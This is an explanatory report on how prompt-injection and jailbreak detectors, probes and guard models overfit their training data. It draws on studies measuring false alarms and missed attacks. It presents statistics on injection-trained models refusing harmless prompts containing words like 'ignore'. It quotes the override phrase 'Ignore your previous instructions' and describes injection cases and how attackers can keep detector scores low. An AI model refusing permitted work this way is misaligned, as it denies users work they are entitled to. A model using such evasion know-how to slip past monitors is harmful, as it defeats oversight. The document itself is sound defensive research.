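# Overfitting in specialised AI detectors: false alarms on legitimate data and missed new threats

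## What is a specialised detector, and when is it overfitted?

A specialised detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples of one kind of threat, such as malicious prompts or hostile web traffic. It gives each new input a score for how much it looks like a threat, and flags the input if the score passes a chosen threshold. Companies put these detectors in front of language models, agents and web servers because they are cheap enough to run on every input. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, can do a similar job without training on labelled examples of the task if someone asks it whether an input is an attack, but it costs more and takes longer.

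An overfitted detector has adapted so closely to its training examples that it does worse on new inputs. It raises more false alarms on harmless inputs and misses more real attacks. Much of the research on specialised detectors concerns a form of overfitting that does not show up in the usual test, which uses examples set aside from the training data.

Two attacks on language models come up throughout that research. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model carries them out. In a jailbreak, someone words a prompt to override the model's built-in safety features. Both definitions follow *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's documentation for a freely available detector. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a real injection in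 which a single crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything.

The two attacks overlap because an attacker can put jailbreak wording into a web page, so Prompt Guard 2 uses a single label, "malicious", for both. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta narrowed this version to explicit jailbreak techniques, wherever they appear. A politely worded injection that uses none of them may therefore be outside the detector's scope, in which case missing it is not a sign of overfitting.

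### Where the detectors sit

Text classifiers work on the input itself. Meta made Prompt Guard 2 by fine-tuning (training further on labelled examples) two small BERT-type models, which label text rather than write it. The models have 86 million and 22 million parameters, and each takes a string of up to 512 tokens (word pieces) and returns a score. In Meta's documentation, "Hello, world!" gets 0.001, and a string that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions" gets 1.000.

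The effect of a flag or a miss depends on the system around the detector. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe a travel-planning agent that fetches a review page containing an attacker's hidden instructions. If Prompt Guard flags the page, the system drops it from the agent's context. If Prompt Guard misses it, a larger model that audits the agent's reasoning may still stop the attack. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, study a simpler and common arrangement, the gateway, which blocks whatever the detector flags and forwards the rest. They point out that a block there is final. The prompt never reaches the chatbot, whereas a user can sometimes get past a chatbot's own mistaken refusal by rephrasing.

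Guard models are larger language models fine-tuned for the same work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's guard models, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small guard model checks every exchange between user and assistant, and a model about three times its size checks only the exchanges the small one flags, roughly a tenth of the traffic. Because a flag at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, Anthropic can set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms there.

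A linear probe takes a different input: the activations, which are the internal numbers a language model computes while it processes a text. In its simplest form the probe calculates

score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations averaged over the text, w is a list of weights fixed in training, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost.

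Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes and small neural networks, and also paired probes with a language model. A prompt that scores below a lower threshold passes, one above an upper threshold counts as an attack, and one in between goes to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Kale and Vishwanath study probes that screen tool outputs, meaning the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. Every output such a probe flags goes to a slower check that takes about a second. Other probes look for deception by the language model itself.

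Web traffic classifiers have much the same design. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested several as the fast tier of a two-tier system, including a fine-tuned text model with 149 million parameters. The fast tier can close a request as benign, raise an alert, or escalate to a slow tier, which may be a large language model or a human analyst. An attack that the fast tier closes is not examined again.

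Where a detector is deployed affects the harm from a false alarm far more than the harm from a miss. At a gateway, a false alarm blocks a user's request. When a second check follows the detector, a false alarm uses some computing or an analyst's time. A miss does the same damage in both places, unless another safeguard checks what the detector let through.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

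The standard measures come from counting. Suppose someone runs a detector on 1,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks, and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All inputs | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, 90 of 135, or about 67%. Even if the detector stays the same, precision falls when the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks, is lower. Some studies report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is about 0.77 here.

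All these figures apply to a single threshold. Raising the threshold can reduce both recall and FPR but never increase either, so an operator has to trade misses against false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath compare a default threshold of 0.5 with one set so that the probe flags 1% of an application's normal tool outputs. An operator can set the second threshold without any examples of attacks.

AUROC (or AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input. It doesn't depend on a threshold. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Many papers use AUROC as their main metric, but it can make a detector look much better than it is.

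*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduced Meta's first Prompt Guard and reported that it "generalizes well to new distributions". Chennabasappa and colleagues later tested it on a private benchmark built from datasets not used in its training. On English text, its AUROC was 0.987, slightly better than the 0.98 of the larger Prompt Guard 2. But at a 1% false positive rate, it caught 21.2% of attacks, while the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5%. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 had the best AUROC of the three, 0.995, and a recall of 88.7%.

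A small group of harmless inputs with very high scores can sharply reduce the share of attacks a detector catches at a low false-alarm rate, while barely lowering its AUROC. Suppose 1.6% of harmless inputs score higher than 79% of the attacks but lower than the other 21%, and every other harmless input scores below all the attacks. The ranking is then wrong for only 1.6% × 79%, or about 1.3%, of all pairs of a harmless input and an attack, so AUROC is 0.987. But to flag no more than 1% of harmless inputs, the operator must set the threshold within the range of that 1.6%, and only 21% of attacks score above it. This example is hypothetical, and the first Prompt Guard's scores may have been distributed differently.

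The phrase "hallucinating adversarial intent" is a figure of speech for such high scores on harmless data. The formula for a probe's score has no term for anyone's purpose, and the labels need not refer to one either. Kale and Vishwanath's labels, for example, record whether an agent has just read injected text. The detectors that Shire and Kim test receive a single string, with no information about who sent it or why. They have to give "Ignore your previous instructions" the same score whether it comes from an attack or from a lecture on attacks. A language model's activations may well carry information closer to intent than the words alone do, but a high score is not evidence that the detector uses it.

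### Two kinds of overfitting

In textbook overfitting, a classifier does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples from the same source, because it has in effect memorised the training data. Developers check for this by testing the classifier on data they kept out of training. They can often fix it by adding more data or a penalty on complexity.

Specialised detectors often pass that check and fail anyway. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for 1,000 passes over the training data, which can lead to memorisation, but saw little or no overfitting on their validation sets. Yet probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, which are a normal part of Gemini's traffic. The probes had fitted the short prompts without memorising them, which is overfitting to the source of the data. It shows up under distribution shift, when the data a detector is later used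 on differs from its training data.

Each fault corresponds to a gap between two error rates. Textbook overfitting is the error on fresh data from the training sources minus the error on the training data. Overfitting to the source is the error on data from other sources minus the error on fresh data from the training sources. A developer who tests only on data from the training sources can measure only the textbook gap.

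Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much worse detectors perform on datasets they weren't trained on. Fomin collected 105,000 attacks and harmless prompts from 18 datasets and trained linear probes on the activations of several open language models. Fomin first used conventional cross-validation, shuffling all the samples together, training on four fifths and testing on the remaining fifth, in rotation. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, this gave an AUROC of 0.996, and separate test sets from six of the same datasets gave 0.997. When Fomin instead trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, AUROC fell to 0.912. This means a harmless input outscored an attack in about 8.8% of pairs when the dataset was new, compared with 0.4% in the conventional test. Across four language models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

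The size of that fall may partly reflect how the 0.912 was calculated, since it pools scores from many separately trained probes. If the probes score on different scales, pooling alone makes the ranking worse. Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids this problem, and Fomin still found losses, ranging from 1.2 to 25.4 points. Eleven of the datasets also contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognises the dataset can infer the label. This cannot fully explain the losses, because they still averaged 12.5 points on the mixed datasets, excluding one lopsided dataset.

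These figures compare probes on the same dataset, and a probe trained on other examples from that dataset does better than one that was not. The gap therefore cannot be explained by the omitted datasets being harder. The probe may have relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make an input an attack. Or the new dataset may contain attacks that none of the training examples could have prepared the probe for. These two causes need different remedies, and a developer cannot tell which is needed from a single score on new data.

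Overfitting produces both errors that matter to an operator, false alarms and missed attacks. Shire and Kim trained a detector to an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data and found that it still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts from public collections. They chose prompts on topics close to security as a stress test, so this figure is not an estimate of the false alarm rate in ordinary use. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that fine-tuned classifiers confidently classified as benign many web attacks of a type excluded from training.

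### The closed-world assumption

Security researchers had the same worry long before prompt filters existed. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning, already a commercial success in fields such as product recommendation, was so little used in working systems for detecting network intrusions. They focused mainly on anomaly detection, in which a program learns a profile of normal traffic and flags deviations as possible attacks.

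That method relies on the closed-world assumption that the training data cover everything the program will encounter, so anything that does not match the known examples must belong to the other class. Sommer and Paxson argued that this assumption does not hold for networks. Legitimate traffic varies greatly and keeps changing, so plenty of unusual activity is innocent. Machine learning is also much better at finding activity similar to its training examples than at recognising something new, yet intrusion detectors are meant to recognise new attacks. They offered guidelines for better research and did not advise abandoning the approach.

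A specialised detector learns from examples of attacks as well as examples of normal inputs. The attack examples help it catch similar attacks, but neither set can be complete. No collection of harmless prompts covers everything people will type, and attackers can exploit a flaw before anyone else knows about it. Kisielewicz and colleagues cite earlier research which found that such attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. During that time, a detector's makers have no labelled examples of the attack to train it on.

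How open the world is depends on the deployment. A detector that guards one product, with a fixed set of tools and a known kind of user, faces less variety than one that its makers ship to every customer. For this reason, Kale and Vishwanath test their probes both in applications that supplied training data and in applications that did not. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on data from the application it will protect. This can bring harmless traffic much nearer to a closed world, since an operator can record its own traffic. It helps less with attacks, because attackers can choose theirs after training ends.

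## What does a detector learn from a narrow set of attacks?

A detector's developer doesn't tell it what makes an input an attack. The developer supplies examples labelled "attack" or "harmless", and training adjusts the detector's weights until its scores match the labels. For an example with label y (1 for an attack, 0 for a harmless input) and score p, the usual penalty is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

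The penalty is close to zero when the score is right and grows without limit as the detector becomes more confident in a wrong answer. In a linear probe, each training step changes the weight of a feature x in proportion to the average of (y − p) × x over the examples, where y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless input, and p is the probe's score. Suppose x is 1 if a prompt contains a certain word and 0 if it does not, and the probe starts by scoring everything at 0.5. Each attack that contains the word pushes the weight up, and each harmless input that contains it pushes the weight down by the same amount. The weight therefore rises if the word appears in more attacks than harmless inputs, even if it has nothing to do with attacking.

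As the detector's scores improve, the difference between label and score, y − p, shrinks towards zero, and training does less to make the detector learn other features. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues note in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that this loss, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

### One word, two kinds of error

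In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, most of the attacks contain the word "ignore". A detector that flags the word does very well on this set. Among software developers, it raises false alarms, because they often ask things like how to make a program ignore a folder. It also misses most attacks once attackers switch to a new type that rarely uses the word.

| | Inputs containing "ignore" | Result of flagging the word |
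|---|---|---|
| Training attacks | 900 of 1,000 | 90% recall |
| Harmless training inputs | 10 of 1,000 | 1% FPR |
| New type of attack | 50 of 1,000 | 5% recall |
| Harmless developer questions | 200 of 1,000 | 20% FPR |

One shortcut has caused both the false alarms and the missed attacks. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, the rule's accuracy falls from 94.5% to 42.5%, which is worse than chance. The word is now four times as common in harmless inputs as in attacks, so a flag is evidence that the input is harmless.

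Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because it reduces one type of error by increasing the other, and here both increased. A test on new examples from the training sources would have given about 90% and 1% again.

A real detector uses more than one word. It is still penalised on the 100 training attacks without "ignore", so it learns other features for them, but from the same narrow set of examples. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), which examines language model agents trained to resist injections, describes three regularities in the training data. Attacks often contain trigger phrases, while harmless examples with similar wording are scarce. Injections usually arrive in tool outputs, near the end of the text, so position predicts the label. Security tasks, such as authenticating a user, appear more often in the attack examples. The paper attributes both missed attacks and refusals of harmless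 requests to these patterns.

Adapting a detector to a new use can also introduce a shortcut. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 created one involving the website that hosted a page. The researchers tracked this shortcut through false alarms on harmless Wikipedia pages.

### Why shortcuts pass the usual test

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network can learn by the data they work on. Some rules work only on the training examples, which is overfitting in the usual sense. A shortcut also works on new examples from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically from them. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data.

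Researchers illustrated this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three features could separate the two: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and location. The network learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the researchers removed the link between location and label.

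The same paper describes a medical case that is closer to threat detection. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, recognising the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well.

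More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help, because even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts (Geirhos et al.). The mix of sources also matters. An early version of *GuardNet* (2026), a prompt detector built from small neural networks, had a high F1 on data like its training set but 0.46 on a dataset it had not seen.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Prompt collections can cause the same problem as the hospitals, especially if they contain only attacks or only harmless text. One of the harmless collections that Fomin used contains emails from the company Enron. One of the attack sets, Mosscap, contains attempts to extract a password, all with the same system prompt, a standing instruction to keep the password secret. A probe can label these examples correctly by recognising the layout of an Enron email or the Mosscap system prompt, without detecting an attack.

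Such a probe loses that advantage when Fomin keeps the whole dataset out of training, a method known as leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO). For each dataset Dᵢ,

LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

where f is the classifier and the metric can be accuracy or AUROC. The fall from cross-validation differed between the four language models he probed.

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Reported fall (points) |
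|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded values for the smallest model imply a fall of 16.9 points rather than 16.5.) The two larger models lost less, but size alone does not seem to solve the problem. With the dataset left out, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 reached 0.910, about the same as the probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

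Results for single datasets show both errors. The Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had trained on none. The share of Mosscap attacks it missed also rose, from 0.5% to 20.6%, when it had not trained on that dataset. The samples in the two tests were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

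Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overestimate how well a detector handles new data. Fomin found that 10.5% of the samples had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts, and expects that removing them would widen the gap. Datasets can also resemble each other without sharing any text. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both collect direct requests for harmful content. When Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

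*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a similar result with a BERT classifier. The classifier was nearly perfect on three types of jailbreak that were left out of training but closely resembled types in the training data. Its performance fell most on appeals to ethics, the type least like the rest.

### Which features depend on one dataset?

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out what his probes relied on. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role-play or email formatting. For Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 131,072 features, and about 47 are active for each token.

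He first trained a classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using these features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among 18 datasets. Geirhos and colleagues recommend this kind of test for spotting distribution shift. The result shows that information about the source is available to an attack probe, but not that the probe uses it.

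Fomin's coefficient-retention metric addresses that second point. He trained an attack probe on the features from all the datasets and then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 4 in the full probe, stays above 3.6 in most of the retrained probes, and drops to 0.4 when Mosscap is missing. Its retention is 0.1, so nearly all its weight depended on one dataset. A negative retention means that the weight changed sign.

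Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active at least one and a half times as often in attacks as in harmless inputs, so they would look sound to someone who checked only how often they occur. One of these six kept just 3% of its weight when Fomin left out one dataset.

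A feature with low retention may still be relevant to attacks. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a good feature for detecting it will lose most of its weight when that dataset is removed. Low retention shows that a feature's weight depends on one source, but someone still has to examine the feature to judge whether it is a shortcut in the sense of this report.

When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts on Llama, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the fall in performance.

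Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma, and none came close to closing it.

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train the classifier so that a second classifier cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance attacks and harmless inputs | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Weight samples by one over the square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
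| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Weight samples by one over dataset size | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The last result suggests why the problem is hard to fix. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information that helps detect attacks. The effect varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and falling by 34.4 points on a set of injections in tool outputs. Fomin describes this as partial overlap between the two kinds of information and does not treat it as proof that they cannot be separated. He did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better versions might do more.

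### What had the probes learned?

Fomin's method starts from a trained probe and looks for suspicious features. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead changed the text and observed how the probes responded. They trained the probes on the activations of seven language models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Each training set was very narrow, combining one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset.

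The researchers trained probes on harmless instructions from a dataset called Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on fresh examples from each probe's two training datasets, but fell on three new datasets. They summarise the falls as 15 to 99 percentage points, although their own results include smaller ones. Accuracy fell by 4.2 to 20.8 points on Dolly, a set of harmless prompts, and by 56.2 to 99.4 points on AdvBench and HarmBench. One probe on Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench requests.

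Most of those probes' errors were misses, which their training data may partly explain. One of the harmful sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while Alpaca consists of instructions. A probe could separate the two fairly well by grammar and would then pass a harmful request phrased as an instruction. Grammar cannot be the whole explanation, because Dolly also contains questions and the probes passed most of it.

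Comparing these results with Fomin's gives a rough idea of how much variety in training helps. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15.2% or 41.7% of AdvBench and 7.5% or 29.0% of HarmBench, depending on the harmful training set. Fomin's probe on the same model, trained on every dataset except the one being tested, caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. The two studies used different types of classifier and different samples, so variety may not account for all of the difference.

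Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes were responding to. They first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on fresh examples from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore score highly on such data without using the meaning of the text. This doesn't show that the probes work the same way, since two classifiers can reach the same answers by different methods.

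In the next experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, which had classified at least 98.6% of the original requests correctly, flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions.

GPT-4o then reworded some of these harmless requests to remove the phrasing of the originals while keeping the requests' meaning. The probes correctly passed between 82.7% and 100% of the reworded versions. For Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, the rewording cut the false positive rate from 79.4% to 4.0%, so the phrasing accounts for most of those false alarms.

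Swapping the harmful words had some effect, since between 8% and 37% of the altered requests passed. But the probes didn't have to give those words much weight in training, because every example phrased like an AdvBench request was an attack, and the phrasing alone was enough to get the label right. Relying on phrasing would have caused errors if the training data had included matched negatives, which are harmless examples that differ from an attack only in the attack itself. The probes also raised false alarms on harmless questions containing alarming vocabulary, which the next section covers.

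Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn superficial patterns, and they suggest that this is inherent to the method. Their evidence for the first claim is good, at least for probes trained on two datasets. The second is harder to accept, because all the probes had the same narrow kind of training data. They failed in much the same way with activations from early, middle and late layers of the models, and with three types of classifier, but the fault could still lie in the data rather than in probing.

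The researchers also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were harmful, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the models recognise harm but the probes fail to use that information. They may well be right, but they report no such test on the altered requests, where the probes did badly.

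Wang and colleagues' probes gave too much weight to the form of a request and too little to its content, but other detectors can learn nearly the opposite rule. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found in a controlled experiment that prompt-injection detectors respond to harmful-sounding content rather than to the structure of an injection. An attacker can therefore keep the score low by placing the injection in harmless content. The shortcut a detector learns seems to depend on which features happened to separate attacks from harmless inputs in its training data.

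### Equal scores, different detectors

So far the training data have favoured the shortcut, but sometimes they favour neither the shortcut nor the intended rule. In the "ignore" example, this would happen if the 900 training attacks and 10 harmless inputs containing the word also contained an order to abandon the current task, and no other training example contained such an order. A detector that looks for the order would then get the same results as one that looks for the word, both on the training data and on any test drawn from the same source. The two would give different results on a developer's question about ignoring a folder, but the test contains no such question.

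In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a network's initial weights, then determine which classifier the developer gets.

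They distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the shortcut improves the score on the training source, so the best-scoring classifier has to use it. Fomin's all-attack and all-harmless datasets create this kind of conflict, so retraining on the same data will tend to reproduce the same defect. When a procedure is underspecified, retraining can produce a classifier with different defects, or possibly none.

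McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* how large the differences can be for a text classifier. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

The researchers then tested whether the same classifiers relied on a shortcut: assuming that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, so some runs had adopted the shortcut completely while others had at least partly avoided it.

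D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the standard images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

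Neither experiment involved attacks, but Prompt Guard 2 and many other text detectors are fine-tuned BERT-type models. If a developer trains such a detector only once, its results on new data may therefore reflect luck as well as the quality of the method. Training it several times with different seeds would help to separate the two. If all the runs fail on the new data in the same way, the training data are probably the cause, whereas different failures mean that the training data fit more than one rule.

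Chance affects Fomin's probes less, because his fitting procedure always gives the same weights for the same data. A developer still has to choose which language model to probe, and at which layer and token. In Fomin's tests on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe using activations from the end of the user's message caught 71.4% of a set of email injections, while one using activations from four tokens later caught 29.1%. On HarmBench, the later position was better, catching 65.0% compared with 42.8%.

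The choice of language model made an even bigger difference. In cross-validation, the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B did slightly better than the one on Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer relying on cross-validation would have picked the Qwen probe. But when a set of injections in tool outputs was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of them and the Qwen probe caught none. D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification for a fixed type of model, so this is a looser case of it, but the developer faces the same difficulty.

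## Why does harmless text get flagged as an attack?

Ordinary test sets rarely show how many false alarms a detector's shortcuts cause, because most of their harmless examples look nothing like attacks. Researchers have therefore built tests from hard benign inputs, which are harmless but resemble attacks in wording, subject or format. Papers often call false alarms on these inputs "over-defense".

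### Prompts built around trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, made a set of 339 harmless prompts called NotInject, which several later studies have used. They began by looking for trigger words, meaning words that are common in injections but uncommon in ordinary prompts. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and again in a collection of harmless prompts, and calculated for each word w

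Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank among the harmless prompts and R_m its rank among the attacks. A word that ranked 4,000th in harmless prompts and 100th in attacks would get 3,900. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and then three people with security expertise removed words with no particular link to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word each, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked them by hand.

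Because NotInject contains no attacks, a detector's FPR on it is 100% minus its accuracy. Li and Liu also measured each detector's recall and its FPR on other harmless prompts, averaging each measure over two datasets.

| Detector | FPR, NotInject | FPR, other harmless prompts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
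| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard (commercial) | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

ProtectAI's detector got 56.6% of NotInject right, while the other three open injection detectors got less than 6% right. Li and Liu's summary, that accuracy fell to around 60%, close to random guessing, therefore fits only ProtectAI's detector. The comparison with guessing also means little, since a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3, a guard model for unsafe content in general, came close to that score but caught only 28.3% of the attacks.

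The same caution applies to newer guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports much lower false positive rates on NotInject for several general safety guards, two of which flagged none of the prompts. The worst, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The rates may be low because these guards have learned to ignore trigger words, or because they don't screen for injections.

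Trigger words probably explain little of the problem for three of the detectors in the table, because these also flagged about two thirds or more of the other harmless prompts. The effect of trigger words is clearer for ProtectAI's detector, which flagged 2.8% of the harmless prompts in PINT, a benchmark from the security company Lakera, but 23.9% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word, 52.2% with two and 54.0% with three. However, trigger words may not explain the whole increase, because the topics also change with the number of trigger words. Technical questions make up 16 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word and 41 of the 113 with three.

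Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran a better-controlled test. They made two altered copies of each harmless prompt. To one they added a word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", where the grammar allowed it. To the other they added a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. The attack word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the neutral term did not. This is good evidence that a single word can cause a false alarm, although 50% is the worst case.

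Much of their study concerns language models fine-tuned to refuse injections rather than separate detectors, but both are trained similarly and learn similar shortcuts. In another experiment, the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 trained with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Before that training, the model had refused 0.5% and 4%. The second question's position seems to have been enough to trigger most of the refusals.

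The same word can also trigger false alarms in some contexts but not others. *The Autonomy Tax* tested fine-tuned models on 61 harmless samples containing words like "ignore" and "bypass". Models trained with StruQ refused 70% to 71% of them regardless of subject, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Models trained with another method, SecAlign, refused 45% to 65% of the samples about security but only 3.3% to 6.7% of those on other subjects. A test limited to everyday uses of "ignore" would have missed most of SecAlign's false alarms.

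### Training against the trigger words

Li and Liu also tried to remove the bias. They fine-tuned a BERT-type model on about 61,000 harmless prompts and 15,700 attacks from public datasets. An early version wrongly flagged 24.8% of NotInject. They then added 435 attacks in 17 formats that were scarce in the data, such as emails and log files. Recall rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the FPR on NotInject also rose, to 35.7%, perhaps because the new attacks contained more trigger words and there were no new harmless prompts to offset them.

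The researchers fed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, to find out which ones it had become biased against. A single token can't be an injection, so any flagged token pointed to a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless prompts from random combinations of one, two or three of the flagged tokens. The researchers added these prompts to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The FPR on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and recall rose slightly, to 77.4%. Retraining from scratch seems to have mattered, since fine-tuning the existing detector on the new data only reduced the FPR to 31.9%.

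Li and Liu called their detector InjecGuard and later renamed it PIGuard. Its accuracy averaged 83.5% across NotInject, other harmless prompts and attacks, compared with 63.8% for ProtectAI's detector. Li and Liu report this gain of 19.7 percentage points as 30.8% because they divide it by ProtectAI's score. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, gives 30.4%.

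The number of added prompts turned out to be a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

| Harmless prompts added | FPR, NotInject | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average accuracy, apparently on the same test sets used for the final comparison. This makes the result look slightly better than it is. The method still did better than an existing technique for reducing shortcuts, which lowered the FPR to 13.3% but cut recall to 65.5%.

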